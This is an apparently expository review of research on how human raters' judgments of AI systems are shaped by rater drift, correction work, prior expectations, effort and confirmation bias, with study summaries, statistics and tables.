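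Kern and colleagues also trained BERT, a language model that is very small by current standards, on the labels from each layout. Models trained to detect offensive language scored between 0.772 and 0.802 for balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on tweets with the label and its accuracy on tweets without it. Models trained to detect hate speech scored between 0.681 and 0.704. The offensive-language models did worse when tested against second-pass labels than first-pass labels, which Kern and colleagues suggest may be due to fatigue.

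If annotators consistently become more reluctant to call a tweet offensive, a model trained on their labels can learn the new standard. But if they become careless, their labels contain more noise, and even a good model will disagree with them more often.

### Following individual raters over time

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) follows individual annotators through their work, using records from CIFAR-10H, a project in which each annotator sorted 200 images into categories, with ten attention checks along the way. One annotator was almost perfect for about 120 images, then got much worse, and passed only six of the checks. Another improved at first, stayed near-perfect for most of the session, slipped in the second half and then partly recovered. The second annotator passed eight checks and would have looked reliable to anyone who examined only those.

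The researchers picked these annotators because they drifted, so the examples do not show how common drift is. The researchers could tell that accuracy had fallen because the images had correct answers. If the annotators had been scoring the helpfulness of chatbot responses, a run of low scores near the end could have meant carelessness, a stricter standard or worse responses.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) checked for drift in how two annotators labelled examples of antithesis in research papers. One of the possible labels was "annoying". The researchers secretly repeated 80 items for each annotator. The first annotator gave the same label again for 61 of them (76%), and the second for 67 (84%). The first annotator's changes involving "annoying" roughly balanced, with three items changed to that label and four changed from it. The second changed two items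 to "annoying" and none from it.

The second annotator labelled the items in two batches on different days. Among items from 2026 papers, the share labelled annoying rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second. The rate was flat within each batch, so checking for a gradual trend during a day's work would have missed the change.

The hidden repeats could also easily have failed to reveal this shift. A rise of 4.4 percentage points would change only three or four labels out of 80, even if every item and its repeat had been rated on different days. When a label is rare, a change in a rater's standard can nearly double how often she uses it while leaving almost all her answers the same.

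The annotators labelled the second batch after the researchers had analysed the first, so knowledge of the early results might also have influenced the later labels. The researchers checked for this and found that, for the first annotator, most of the main findings were already present in the first batch, although one association appeared only in the second.

Agreement between raters is another common check, and it can fall as a project goes on. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) notes that agreement on Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá texts declined across batches of NaijaSenti, a collection of texts labelled for sentiment. NaijaSenti's creators had reported the decline but not investigated its cause.

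Falling agreement suggests that raters have become less careful or started to apply different standards. Steady agreement is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because raters can all shift in the same direction. If five raters attend the same refresher session and all become half a point stricter, they will agree as much as before but give lower scores to outputs of the same quality.

### When scoring lasts for weeks

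Suppose a team of raters finishes training, then scores version 1 of a chatbot in the first week and version 2 in the sixth. Version 2 is better by 0.3 points, but the raters have become stricter by the same amount. The average score doesn't change, and the developer concludes that version 2 is no better. If the raters had become more lenient by 0.3 points, the same improvement would have looked twice as large.

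Mixing the versions in random order protects the comparison, as *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* points out for its own groups of papers. Each version then gets a similar mix of early and late scores, so a general change of standard affects both about equally. Random order doesn't protect a score that is used without a comparison, such as an attack success rate. If a rater's standard for "harmful" moved as much as the second annotator's standard for "annoying" seems to have, a success rate of 5% could become 9% with no change in the model.

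The direction of the drift is hard to predict. Training that teaches people to notice faults should make them stricter. Weeks of reading abuse could make raters quicker to see malice, or could make a mild insult seem hardly worth marking, which would lower the harm ratings in a red-team exercise. Kern's annotators said "yes" less often in a second pass, while the annotator of research papers used "annoying" more often on a later day. These were different tasks over short periods, so neither result reliably predicts how raters will change after six weeks of rating chatbots.

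If a rater works on only one system, drift in her standard is also easy to confuse with an investment effect, unless she scores some of a rival system's outputs in the same sessions.

Asking her whether the system has improved since she started would be a poor substitute. She has seen its developer release new versions and may have spent weeks on work meant to improve it. Like the students on the study-skills course, she has good reason to believe it has improved. If the work was tedious, she may also have a motive to remember the early answers as worse than they were.

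## Rating a system after correcting its errors

Researchers can test whether people see improvement in a system because they have worked on it by setting in advance how good the system is at every stage, letting some people believe that they are teaching it, and asking everyone to rate it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan used this method in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), with a system that finds human faces in photographs. People who made corrections trusted the system less than people who did not, whether or not it improved. The researchers had expected people to trust it more if it improved after their corrections.

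### Eighteen mistakes in ninety photographs

Participants went through three rounds of 30 images online, which took about 14 minutes. The researchers had drawn boxes around the faces by hand but presented them as a system's work. They planted mistakes by leaving some faces without a box and putting boxes around things that weren't faces. Everyone saw 18 faulty images among the 90. The system's apparent accuracy rose from 70% in the first round to 80% and then 90% for some participants, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest.

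All participants marked each image as right or wrong. About half of them also had to correct the mistakes by deleting boxes or drawing new ones. The researchers told this half that the system would learn from their corrections between rounds, and made them wait 45 seconds each time while it supposedly updated. They told the other half that their answers would go to the research team at the end.

The prediction came from studies of human teams, in which people trusted a leader who considered their input and lost trust in one who ignored it. By analogy, people who corrected a system's errors would feel invested in it if it improved and turn against it if it didn't. Effort justification also predicts that people who did more work would give higher ratings.

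After each round, participants estimated the system's accuracy. At the end, they rated their agreement with three statements about trust, such as "The system performs reliably", on a seven-point scale. Among the 153 people in the analysis, correctors gave lower accuracy estimates (F = 6.99, p < 0.01) and lower trust ratings (F = 7.61, p < 0.01). These statistics correspond to differences of about 0.43 and 0.45 standard deviations, each with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.1 to 0.8. Both differences are about as large as the corrected average effect Pelled found for assembling a product, but in the opposite direction.

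Neither difference depended detectably on whether the system got better or worse. People noticed the trend, and correctors who saw accuracy rise were more confident that the system was using their corrections than correctors who saw no change. But believing they had taught the system something does not seem to have made them like it more. With only about 25 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

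Both groups saw the same images and participants did not choose whether to be correctors, so the experiment is close to a direct test of the investment effect, and the effect is negative. However, each person rated only one system. Someone irritated by drawing boxes might have given a lower rating to any system she saw next, which would mean she had become less lenient in general, not that she disfavoured this system in particular.

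A lower estimate isn't necessarily less accurate. The significance test compares the two groups only with each other, so it doesn't show which was closer to the truth, although the researchers later described the correctors as underestimating. Correctors may also have counted mistakes differently. An image with two missed faces counted as one wrong image, but a corrector had to draw two boxes on it and might have remembered more mistakes than the official tally.

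### Correcting and teaching

The correctors did more work than the other participants, and they also believed that the system was learning from them. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, tried to separate the two. Their Experiment 1 used the same face-finding task with accuracy fixed at 80% in every round. It had four conditions and 107 people in the analysis, but the researchers collected new data for only two of the conditions:

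| | Told that answers went to researchers | Told that the system was learning |
|---|---|---|
| Marked images right or wrong | 2020 data | New data |
| Also corrected the boxes | New data | 2020 data |

If the 2020 participants were spread evenly over their six conditions, about 51 of the 107 people had already contributed to the earlier result. Experiment 1 is therefore not an independent replication. Each row and each column of the design contains one group from 2020 and one new group, so a difference between the two batches of participants should roughly cancel when we compare correctors with non-correctors. But if correcting had a different effect on people who believed they were teaching the system, we couldn't tell that effect apart from a difference between the batches.

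Honeycutt and colleagues write in their abstract that giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy when there was an objectively correct answer, but they report neither effect as significant in their results section. When they compared accuracy estimates from participants who corrected the system with estimates from those who didn't, they got F = 3.71 and printed a p-value of 0.050, though that F corresponds to a p-value of about 0.057. For trust, they report only that they found no significant difference. The one significant difference was that participants who corrected the system viewed its change over the three rounds more negatively (F = 3.95, p just under 0.05).

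The F values for perceived change and estimated accuracy are nearly the same but fall on either side of the usual cut-off, so these results don't show that correcting affects people's sense of change but not their estimates of accuracy. It is more worrying that the results differ from those in 2020, when correctors differed in estimated accuracy and trust but not in perceived change. The difference in estimated accuracy was in the same direction both times, and was about 0.37 standard deviations in Experiment 1 if the groups were of equal size. The evidence for an effect on trust still comes only from the 2020 experiment.

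Telling people that the system was learning made almost no difference to their accuracy estimates (F = 0.17, p = 0.676) and no significant difference to their trust. This part of the experiment most resembles the situation of a labeller who knows that her labels will train a model, and it showed no sign that this knowledge alone changes her opinion of the model. But the people who were told that the system was learning may not have firmly believed it. When asked whether the system correctly used their feedback, they gave an average answer of 4.71 on a seven-point scale, not far above neutral.

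### History or computer science?

The other two experiments in the 2026 paper replaced photographs with passages from textbooks. A simple statistical classifier decided whether each passage came from a history or a computer science book, and listed the five words that contributed most to its decision. To give it faults, the researchers trained it only on the first 70% of each book and made the words "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" count as evidence for history instead of computer science.

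Participants reviewed three rounds of 15 passages, and the classifier got 80% of them right in each round. One group only reviewed its output. A second group corrected the subject when it was wrong, and a third also rewrote the list of five words. Both correcting groups were told, again falsely, that the classifier was learning from them.

In Experiment 2, with 144 crowdworkers, the three groups did not differ significantly in their accuracy estimates (p = 0.389) or their trust (p = 0.431). The same was true in Experiment 3, with 94 computing students (p = 0.422 for accuracy estimates and p = 0.226 for trust). In both experiments, all three groups thought the classifier became more accurate as they went on, though it didn't.

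| Experiment | People | Did correcting lower accuracy estimates? | Did it lower trust? | Estimates from first to last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 2020 | 153 | Yes | Yes | Varied with true accuracy |
| Faces, Experiment 1 | 107 | Not significantly | Not significantly | Fell, though accuracy was constant |
| Textbooks, Experiment 2 | 144 | Not significantly | Not significantly | Rose, though accuracy was constant |
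| Textbooks, Experiment 3 | 94 | Not significantly | Not significantly | Rose, though accuracy was constant |

These null results are weak evidence that correcting had no effect. If correcting had lowered estimates by 0.43 standard deviations, as it did in 2020, a comparison between two groups of 48 (a third of Experiment 2) would have detected the difference only slightly more than half the time. With groups of 31, as in Experiment 3, it would have done so about 40% of the time. The researchers also didn't test whether correcting had a significantly smaller effect for textbooks than for faces.

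The order of the passages may explain part of the imagined improvement. Everyone in Experiment 2 saw the passages in the same order, and estimates rose sharply. When the researchers balanced the order in Experiment 3, estimates still rose, but the effect of the round shrank from 0.166 to 0.045 on their measure of effect size, which runs from 0 to 1. The participants were also different, so the balancing may not be the only reason for the drop.

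Participants also scored the relevance of each list of five words on a five-point scale. This measure is the most like a labeller's work because it asks people to judge one output rather than the whole system. In both experiments, the scores did not differ significantly between people who rewrote the lists and people who only reviewed them. In Experiment 3, everyone's scores rose between the first and last rounds, even though the order was balanced so that later lists were no better on average. It looks like people generally became more lenient over a session of about 24 minutes, and correcting had no detectable effect on this change.

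### Whether people remember the errors they fix

Honeycutt and colleagues think that correcting errors makes them more memorable. Participants only had to click when the system was right, but they had to draw a box when it was wrong. They might therefore remember the 18 images the system got wrong better than the 72 it got right, and underrate the system. Honeycutt and colleagues also suggest that participants simply found the extra work annoying.

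In Experiment 1, correcting errors seemed to matter, and believing that the system learned didn't. This fits the memory explanation and the nuisance explanation equally well. Nobody asked the participants how many errors they remembered, which would have been the obvious test.

The timing of the errors in the 2020 experiment allows a rough test of whether fresh memories of fixing errors reduce trust. Correctors who saw accuracy fall had nine faulty images to fix in the last round, just before the questions about trust, while those who saw it rise had only three. If fresh memories mattered, the gap in trust between correctors and non-correctors should have been widest when accuracy was falling. The researchers found no sign of this, but the groups were too small for this to be strong evidence against the idea.

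The errors people see while training a system can also affect how they rate it later. In *In Automation We Trust*, Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues (2020) studied active learning, in which a system asks people to label selected examples, usually those it is least certain about. Their 605 participants supposedly trained a classifier to recognise a breed of dog by checking its answers on 25 images. Some saw only images on which it had low confidence, and others only those on which it had high confidence. After a pause with a false progress bar, everyone judged its answers on 25 more images, a mix of easy and hard cases.

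People who had trained the classifier on low-confidence images gave it an average trust rating of 5.23 out of 7 during the second set, while those who had trained it on high-confidence images gave it 5.89. The low-confidence group also overruled 22% of its answers, compared with 11% for the high-confidence group. The classifier hadn't learned anything, and both groups' test images came from the same mixture.

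In the 2026 paper, Honeycutt and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that correcting objective errors leads people to distrust a system. The experiment doesn't quite support that, because every participant did the training. Low-confidence images were also more likely to have a wrong answer, so the people who saw them may have trusted the classifier less because they saw it make more mistakes, whether or not they corrected them. The experiment does support a warning about which outputs raters see. If a developer sends one labeller only the prompts a chatbot handles worst, she may come to think it is worse than it is, however little effort she spends on each answer.

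To test whether memory or annoyance explains the lower ratings, a researcher could add a group that redraws boxes the system had already placed correctly. This group would do as much work as the people who fixed mistakes. If the memory explanation is right, its estimates should be higher than the correctors'. If the cause is the tedium of drawing boxes, both groups should rate the system lower.

### Correcting facts and shaping answers

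Honeycutt and colleagues argue that the effect did not appear with textbooks because the feedback was more subjective than it was with faces. A face is either in the box or not, so drawing a box feels like correcting a faulty machine's mistakes. There is no single correct list of the five most relevant words, so rewriting the list may feel more like teaching the system to think as you do. In support, they cite earlier work on a tool that recommended academic papers, whose users found the same recommendations more relevant if they could adjust how the tool chose them.

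This would matter for AI labelling, where one labeller might replace a wrong date in an answer and another might rewrite a correct but stiff reply in a friendlier tone. If Honeycutt and colleagues are right, correcting the date should make people harsher towards the system, while changing the tone should leave their opinion unchanged or improve it.

The experiments provide little support for this explanation, however. The researchers acknowledge that they never varied subjectivity within a single task. The textbook task also came with explanations and had half as many items per round. The supposed feeling of shaping the system can't explain why people thought the classifier was improving, since the group that only reviewed its output thought so too.

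The group that corrected only the subject of a passage is also hard to reconcile with the idea that objective correction lowers ratings. Whether a passage comes from a history book is a matter of fact, so this correction was objective, yet it had no detectable effect on ratings. The reason could be that changing "history" to "computer science" takes a click, while drawing boxes takes longer, but that would explain the result by the amount of work rather than the kind of answer.

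The memory explanation may account for the textbook results without subjectivity playing a part. In the face task, people did extra work only on the system's mistakes. In the textbook task, they could rewrite the word list even when the classifier had named the right subject, so they also spent effort on its successes, which would make its failures stand out less. If this explanation is right, a labeller who edits both good and bad answers would be less likely to form a lower opinion of a system than one who sees only the answers that need correcting.

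### When people can adjust a forecast

Research on forecasting seems to point the other way. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports experiments in which people were far more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its answers a little.

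Participants predicted the ranks, from 0 to 100, of 20 real school students on a maths test and earned a bonus for accuracy. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 points on average. In Study 1, with 288 people, only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, but 76% chose it when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points. In Study 2, with 816 people, 47% chose the model without adjustment and about 70% chose it with adjustment. Participants found the option to adjust forecasts by up to 2 points nearly as attractive as the option to adjust them by up to 10.

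Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, found much the same when 280 people predicted bicycle rentals. Of those who could adjust the model's forecasts within limits, 73.9% chose to use it, compared with 51.1% of those who couldn't. Showing people graphs of how the model used the weather and the time of day made no significant difference. The word lists in the textbook experiments also explained a system's decisions, so this result is a slight reason to doubt that they prevented a negative effect.

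These participants chose the model before adjusting any forecasts, so their preference can't have come from effort they had already invested. They wanted to be able to step in if the model looked wrong. People in the face experiments gave their ratings after doing the work, had no alternative to the system, and had to correct every mistake they noticed.

Being able to adjust a system may also make people more willing to use it without raising their opinion of it. After Studies 1 and 2, participants estimated the model's average error and rated their confidence in it, and Dietvorst and colleagues found no interesting differences between the conditions.

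Study 3 is closer to the face experiments because people worked with the model before rating it. Dietvorst and colleagues had 818 people make ten forecasts, assigning each person to use the model's answers unchanged, adjust them by up to 10 points, or adjust them freely. Everyone then learned how far off their forecasts had been and chose a method for ten more. Of those who had been able to adjust the model's answers, 30% chose to use them unchanged this time, compared with 12% of those who hadn't. The people who could adjust the answers also rated the model more highly relative to themselves.

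The adjusters may have rated the model higher relative to themselves because they had come to think less of their own judgement, rather than more of the model. People who had accepted the model's forecasts had made none of their own, so they had received no feedback on their ability. Dietvorst and colleagues note that this may have left them with more faith in their own judgement.

In this research, participants forecast students' ranks on a test, which are facts, and lost money for getting them wrong. Yet in the 2026 paper, Honeycutt and colleagues class the research as a case where feedback expresses a preference, and describe it as even more subjective than choosing relevant words. If adjusting a forecast is objective work and doesn't make people think worse of the model, then subjectivity doesn't explain the difference between the two sets of results.

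A better candidate explanation is whether people can see the system's error as they work. Someone who draws a box around a face the system missed knows she did better than the system. Someone who moves a forecast from the 60th percentile to the 65th doesn't know whether she has improved it, and later learns only how large her average error was. Iuzzolino and colleagues describe earlier findings that people judge an automated system more harshly when it gets wrong a task they could have done themselves.

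On this view, a labeller who spends her days fixing a chatbot's invented dates and broken links would come to underrate it, because she sees with each correction that she knew better. A labeller who put the same amount of work into adjusting its answers to medical or mathematical questions that she can't fully check wouldn't see this, and might trust the chatbot too much.

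## Rating a model after working with it

People in the face-finding experiments knew nothing about the system before they started, but chatbot users usually know the chatbot's name and have heard how good it is. If that reputation still affects their ratings after an hour's work, a researcher could mistake its effect for an effect of the work. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested how well such expectations persist by misleading people about which language model they were going to use. They report that using the model only partly corrected the first impression.

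### Oversold and undersold

The researchers randomly assigned 162 American crowdworkers to six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Each person first read a page about a model from the same family, with its name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. For a third of the participants, the page described the model they were about to use. Another third, the oversold group, read about a better model, and the remaining third, the undersold group, read about a weaker one. Someone in the oversold group might read about GPT-5 and then work with GPT-3.5.

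Everyone then did three tasks with the model. They tried to recreate a picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and turned sets of letters into funny phrases, such as "Cats Request Tuna Weekends" for CRTW. The instructions asked for at least five minutes on each task and offered $10 for the best entry. Participants rated the model before and after the tasks. Their average ratings before using it were:

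| Model described on the page | Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | Intelligence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the real one | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| The real one | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Weaker than the real one | 3.96 | 4.79 |

The oversold group started 0.25 points (0.43 standard deviations) above the undersold group on the first scale and 0.67 points (0.66 standard deviations) above it on the second. Both gaps are larger than Pelled's corrected estimate of 0.38 for the effect of assembling a product oneself, so a page of advertising may change ratings at least as much as work does.

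After the tasks, the oversold group rated their model lower than before, and the undersold group rated theirs higher. People who had read an accurate page also lowered their ratings slightly. Morabito and colleagues say that the gap between the groups narrowed but did not close. However, they show the changes only in charts and don't give the average ratings after use or a test of the remaining gap, so its size is unclear and it could be due to chance.

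If the gap is real, it probably understates the effect of the page. Nobody can oversell the best model in a family or undersell the worst, so two-thirds of the oversold group used the weakest model and two-thirds of the undersold group used the strongest. People who judged only what they saw should have rated the undersold models higher by the end.

The researchers found no sign that the page affected people less if they used chatbots often or felt comfortable with them, although a sample of this size could easily miss a moderate difference.

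### What changed people's minds

After each task, participants said whether the model had fallen short of, met or exceeded their expectations. The researchers compared the change in each person's ratings with these answers, with the change in the person's confidence that they could do the tasks with the model, and with GPT-5's scores for the quality of the work. The coefficients below show how many standard deviations the change in rating rose for each one-standard-deviation increase in the predictor.

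| Predictor | Change in usefulness rating | Change in intelligence rating |
|---|---|---|
| Model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Gain in confidence | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Quality of the work produced | −0.01 | 0.11 |

The coefficients for quality were not statistically significant. Morabito and colleagues conclude that users rate a model against their expectations rather than by what they produce with it.

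The first row is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because saying that a model exceeded your expectations is almost the same as saying that your opinion of it went up. The researchers argue that the two measures are distinct because people gave them at different times and on different scales, but a person's general mood about the session could still raise both.

The last row concerns changes in ratings, so it doesn't show that final ratings were unrelated to quality. If a woman expects GPT-5 to write an excellent message and it does, her rating stays high and her change is zero, even though the rating accurately reflects the message's quality. The quality scores were also rough, which makes a real connection look weaker. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of only about 0.30 with the average of three human raters, who agreed with one another about as weakly. The scores were still good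 enough to show that better models led to better work (p = 0.0006), while the description on the page had no detectable effect on the work's quality.

This experiment randomised raters' expectations but not their effort, since everyone worked on the same three tasks with the model they rated. The descriptions still led to differences in effort. On the letter task, the oversold group sent many short messages in quick succession, while the undersold group sent fewer, longer ones and built more on the model's suggestions. The undersold group's final phrases were also about half as similar to the model's wording as the oversold group's were. The letter task was the most open-ended and always came last, either of which could explain why the groups differed most there.

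The undersold group may therefore have put more thought into the work, and their opinion of the model rose. Effort justification could have contributed to that rise. But these people also started with low expectations and tended to have better models, which would explain the rise even if effort had no effect.

Response shift, a change in the rater's own standards, is another problem with comparing ratings from before and after use. Someone who has spent ten minutes asking for a better joke may have a new idea of what deserves 6 out of 7 for intelligence. Comparing the groups removes this shift only if it is the same in each, and people who think they have the best model may judge it more strictly. Hiding the model's name from raters, as Morabito and colleagues recommend, would reduce the influence of reputation but not of effort.

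### Whose story it is

Writing a prompt is the chatbot equivalent of assembling a storage box. A person can type three words and accept the result, or spend ten minutes describing what she wants. *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (Joshi and Vogel, 2024) tested whether putting more work into the prompt increases psychological ownership, the feeling that the result belongs to her regardless of who legally owns it.

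In their first experiment, 31 people each produced four stories of 150 to 200 words, with three given nouns as the subject of each story. They wrote one story themselves and had GPT-3.5 write the others from prompts of different lengths. After each story, they answered four questions about ownership, such as how responsible they felt for it, and rated how much effort it had taken. The researchers also used software to measure how similar in meaning each prompt was to the resulting story.

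| What the person wrote | Similarity to the story (0–1) | Effort (1–7) | Ownership (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt of at least 3 words | 0.27 | 1.39 | 1.80 |
| Prompt of 50–100 words | 0.43 | 3.39 | 3.90 |
| Prompt of 150–200 words | 0.59 | 3.94 | 4.57 |
| The story itself | 1 | 4.35 | 6.29 |

People felt more ownership of a story when they wrote a longer prompt for it. The researchers set the prompt lengths, so people's enthusiasm for a story does not explain the increase. But longer prompts both took more effort and put more of people's ideas into the finished story, because people used the extra words to describe the plot.

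The bottom two rows help separate these explanations. Writing a long prompt took nearly as much effort as writing the whole story, and the difference was not significant. Yet people felt far more ownership of the story they wrote themselves. Effort alone can't explain that gap, but how much of the story they wrote can.

A second experiment, with 34 new people, raised the minimum length of the prompt from 150 words to 175 and then 200. Ownership stayed at about 4.6. This result doesn't favour either explanation, because neither people's reported effort nor the similarity between prompt and story increased meaningfully.

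Joshi and Vogel then tried a different kind of effort to encourage longer prompts. If a prompt was short, the person had to hold down the submit button for up to 20 or 60 seconds, depending on the version. Prompts averaged about 75 words instead of 35. The same button could provide a cleaner test of effort justification. Two people would submit an identical prompt and receive an identical story, but one would have to hold the button for a minute first, which adds tedium without changing what she contributed. If people who held the button consistently thought more highly of the story, effort would be the likely reason.

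### Feeling that a text is yours and thinking it is good

A man can feel that a poem is entirely his own and still know that it is terrible, so feeling ownership of a work is different from rating it highly. Norton and colleagues came closer to measuring value, because they had builders bid real money for their boxes. Joshi and Vogel measured ownership but did not ask people how good the stories were. The closest item, from a standard workload questionnaire, was people's rating of their own performance, which showed no meaningful trend across the four conditions.

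In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) followed 302 people as they wrote an argumentative essay with help from GPT-4.1. Before each new prompt, the writers rated their confidence that they could finish the essay alone and their trust in the model to support them. In general, confidence fell and trust rose. Writers who lost confidence were more likely to ask the model to edit the essay directly, and this pattern was associated with weaker authorship. Those whose confidence held steady contributed more of the final text and felt more like its authors.

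Trust is a closer measure of people's opinion of the system than ownership is, and it rose as they worked. However, Park and colleagues did not assign anyone to do more or less work, and the writers may have trusted the model more because they saw that it was good at essays. The researchers asked the writers about ownership and control of the writing, not about its quality. Their results also suggest that people can come to favour a model more while doing less of the work themselves, which is the opposite of an investment effect.

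In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe one task done with AI that felt like their own and one that didn't. The 52 people who finished the survey came largely from the researchers' professional networks and used AI heavily, so their answers are more useful for suggesting ideas than for estimating what most people feel. They tended to claim work they had led or rewritten and disown work they had only approved. One person said, "I reviewed, I looked, I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." Much labelling work resembles this kind of review.

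Some respondents felt more ownership of the text because the AI had done badly and rejecting its attempts had helped them work out what they wanted to write. Someone like this might be proud of the finished text but scornful of the AI, so her effort could lower any rating she then gave the model. The survey did not include quality ratings, so we can't tell from it whether this happens.

Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026) did ask about quality in *Made in the Image of the Creator?* In their second experiment, 250 British adults each recalled one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI. On seven-point scales, they rated the work made alone higher for quality (5.38 versus 4.92) and much higher for effort (5.39 versus 3.86). They also said they had felt more authentic while making it.

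Carson and colleagues ruled out effort justification for only some of their measures, although they say in their abstract that they ruled it out. When they adjusted for perceived effort, the difference in authenticity remained, but the difference in quality disappeared. The quality result is therefore what effort justification would predict.

We would also expect this if effort improves creative work. Someone who spends a month on a painting and five minutes on an AI-generated birthday card may be right that the painting is better. Participants chose which works to recall, and the two sets differed in kind, with 59 craft or hobby projects among the works made alone and 25 among those made with AI. The researchers did not randomly assign people to use AI or to work harder. Nobody else judged the quality of the works, so we can't tell whether people overrated the work that took them more effort.

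*Not Just Novelty* (Long, Gero and Chilton, 2024), a smaller but longer study, had 12 people use an AI tool in ten sessions over three weeks to write tweets introducing scientific topics. They took about four sessions to become familiar with the tool, and then rated the tool itself 12.1% more useful than before. They also felt more ownership of what they wrote.

An investment effect would produce this pattern, but most of the increase came from one feature, which let users edit the prompts. They used it to keep the tool's suggestions relevant and to adjust the style, so the tool may really have become more useful to them. Ratings of the other features did not change, though they probably would have risen too if effort had made users fonder of the tool in general. The study had only 12 users and no comparison group, so it can't show which explanation is right.

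### When people think AI has saved them time

Time is easier to check than quality, because a researcher can compare how long people think a task took with how long it actually took. In 2025 METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, ran a randomised trial with experienced software developers. The developers believed that AI had sped them up, but it had slowed them down by 19% (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, *The efficiency-gain illusion*, 2026). AI coding tools have improved since then, so the slowdown may not apply to current ones. The developers' mistake is still relevant here because they were professionals judging a tool they had just used for familiar work.

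Yu and colleagues looked for a similar mistake in much simpler tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. They asked 600 people to read descriptions of the tasks and predict how long each would take. The researchers then randomly assigned a sample of 1,001 people to do the tasks alone or with GPT-4o.

| | Predicted time | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
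| Working with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved by AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted their speed without AI well but expected to work twice as fast with AI as they actually did. The measured time saving was small enough that it could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and on the easier half of the tasks AI made people about 10 seconds slower. People spent more than half of their time with AI writing the prompt, even though they copied 41% of their prompts straight from the instructions. Predictors seem to have overlooked the time needed to write prompts.

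They also overestimated how much mental effort AI would save, predicting a reduction of 0.90 points on a seven-point scale when the actual reduction was 0.62. Unlike their error about time, this one arose because they expected working alone to be harder than it was. They judged the effort of using AI accurately. Both effort figures were self-reported, so an outside measure confirms only the error about time.

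Effort justification would predict a false belief that AI saved time. A developer who has spent an afternoon rewording requests to a coding assistant has a reason to decide that it helped, because otherwise she has wasted the afternoon. She can't easily check, since she never sees how long the job would have taken without it.

But the people who made predictions for Yu and colleagues overestimated the benefit without doing the tasks for that survey, so they had no effort to justify. (The two samples shared 307 people, but nothing suggests that this produced the result.) The predictors' optimism was also specific to AI, because they expected help from a highly intelligent person to save only about 11 seconds. If people believe in the benefit before they begin, their belief afterwards may be an old expectation that experience did not correct. Similarly, the oversold group's good opinion of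 their model seems to have partly lasted after they used it.

Pleasant or undemanding work can also feel shorter than it is, so a developer who watches an assistant write code may underestimate how long the work took. Or she may know that AI is supposed to make people faster and report what she thinks the researcher expects. None of these explanations requires her to justify anything.

To demonstrate effort justification, a researcher would have to show that more work with the AI raises people's estimate of its benefit. METR randomly varied whether developers could use AI on a task, but not how much effort they had to put into the AI to get the same result.

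The third experiment by Yu and colleagues is a little more relevant. They randomly assigned 592 people to do two tasks with AI, do two tasks alone, or answer a personality questionnaire as a control group. Everyone then did two more easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. Those who had started with AI were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, although people who used AI on the later tasks took about 7 seconds longer.

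Using AI for a few minutes made people think more highly of its speed, relative to people who had worked without it. This could be a small investment effect. People who had started without AI used it no less than the control group did, which suggests that only the AI sessions changed people's behaviour.

Effort is an unlikely cause, however. In the second experiment, people assigned to use AI reported less effort than those assigned to work alone (averages of 1.74 and 2.36). If the same was true in the third, the group that came to favour AI had worked less hard. The increase in later use also appeared whether people's first two tasks were easy or difficult. Yu and colleagues suggest that inertia may be responsible, since people may simply keep using a tool they have just used. The researchers asked about speed only after participants had made their later choices, so some may also have been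 defending those choices rather than the work they had done.

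## Accepting answers after effort spent checking them

Many raters check what a model has already written, whereas writers and programmers use a model to make something new. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found that people who spent about 20 minutes researching a language model's answer became more confident in it on average, even when it was wrong. The researchers study scalable oversight, or how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

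### Sixteen hours of research

The researchers hired 106 British freelancers and paid them $17.50 for each of 48 questions. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. Few participants had professional experience in law or medicine. GPT-4 had already answered all the questions, with explanations, and got 36 right. Participants knew only that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

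For each question, a participant used a slider to show how likely she thought each answer was before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and again after researching the question online. During the research she could look up the question or any claim in GPT-4's answer, but she could not use another AI system. She recorded her screen throughout. The research took 20 minutes a question, for a total of 16 hours spread over several weeks.

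The researchers randomly assigned about half the participants to a control group, which worked from GPT-4's answer alone. The intervention group also received six questions that GPT-4 suggested looking into, such as the exact meaning of a Lojban verb. These suggestions did not improve accuracy, perhaps because many were poor. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, specialists judged that only 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right one.

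| | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answers | 75% | – |
| Control group | 74% | 4 points |
| Intervention group | 73% | 6 points |
| Ten people with no AI help | 73% | 12 points |

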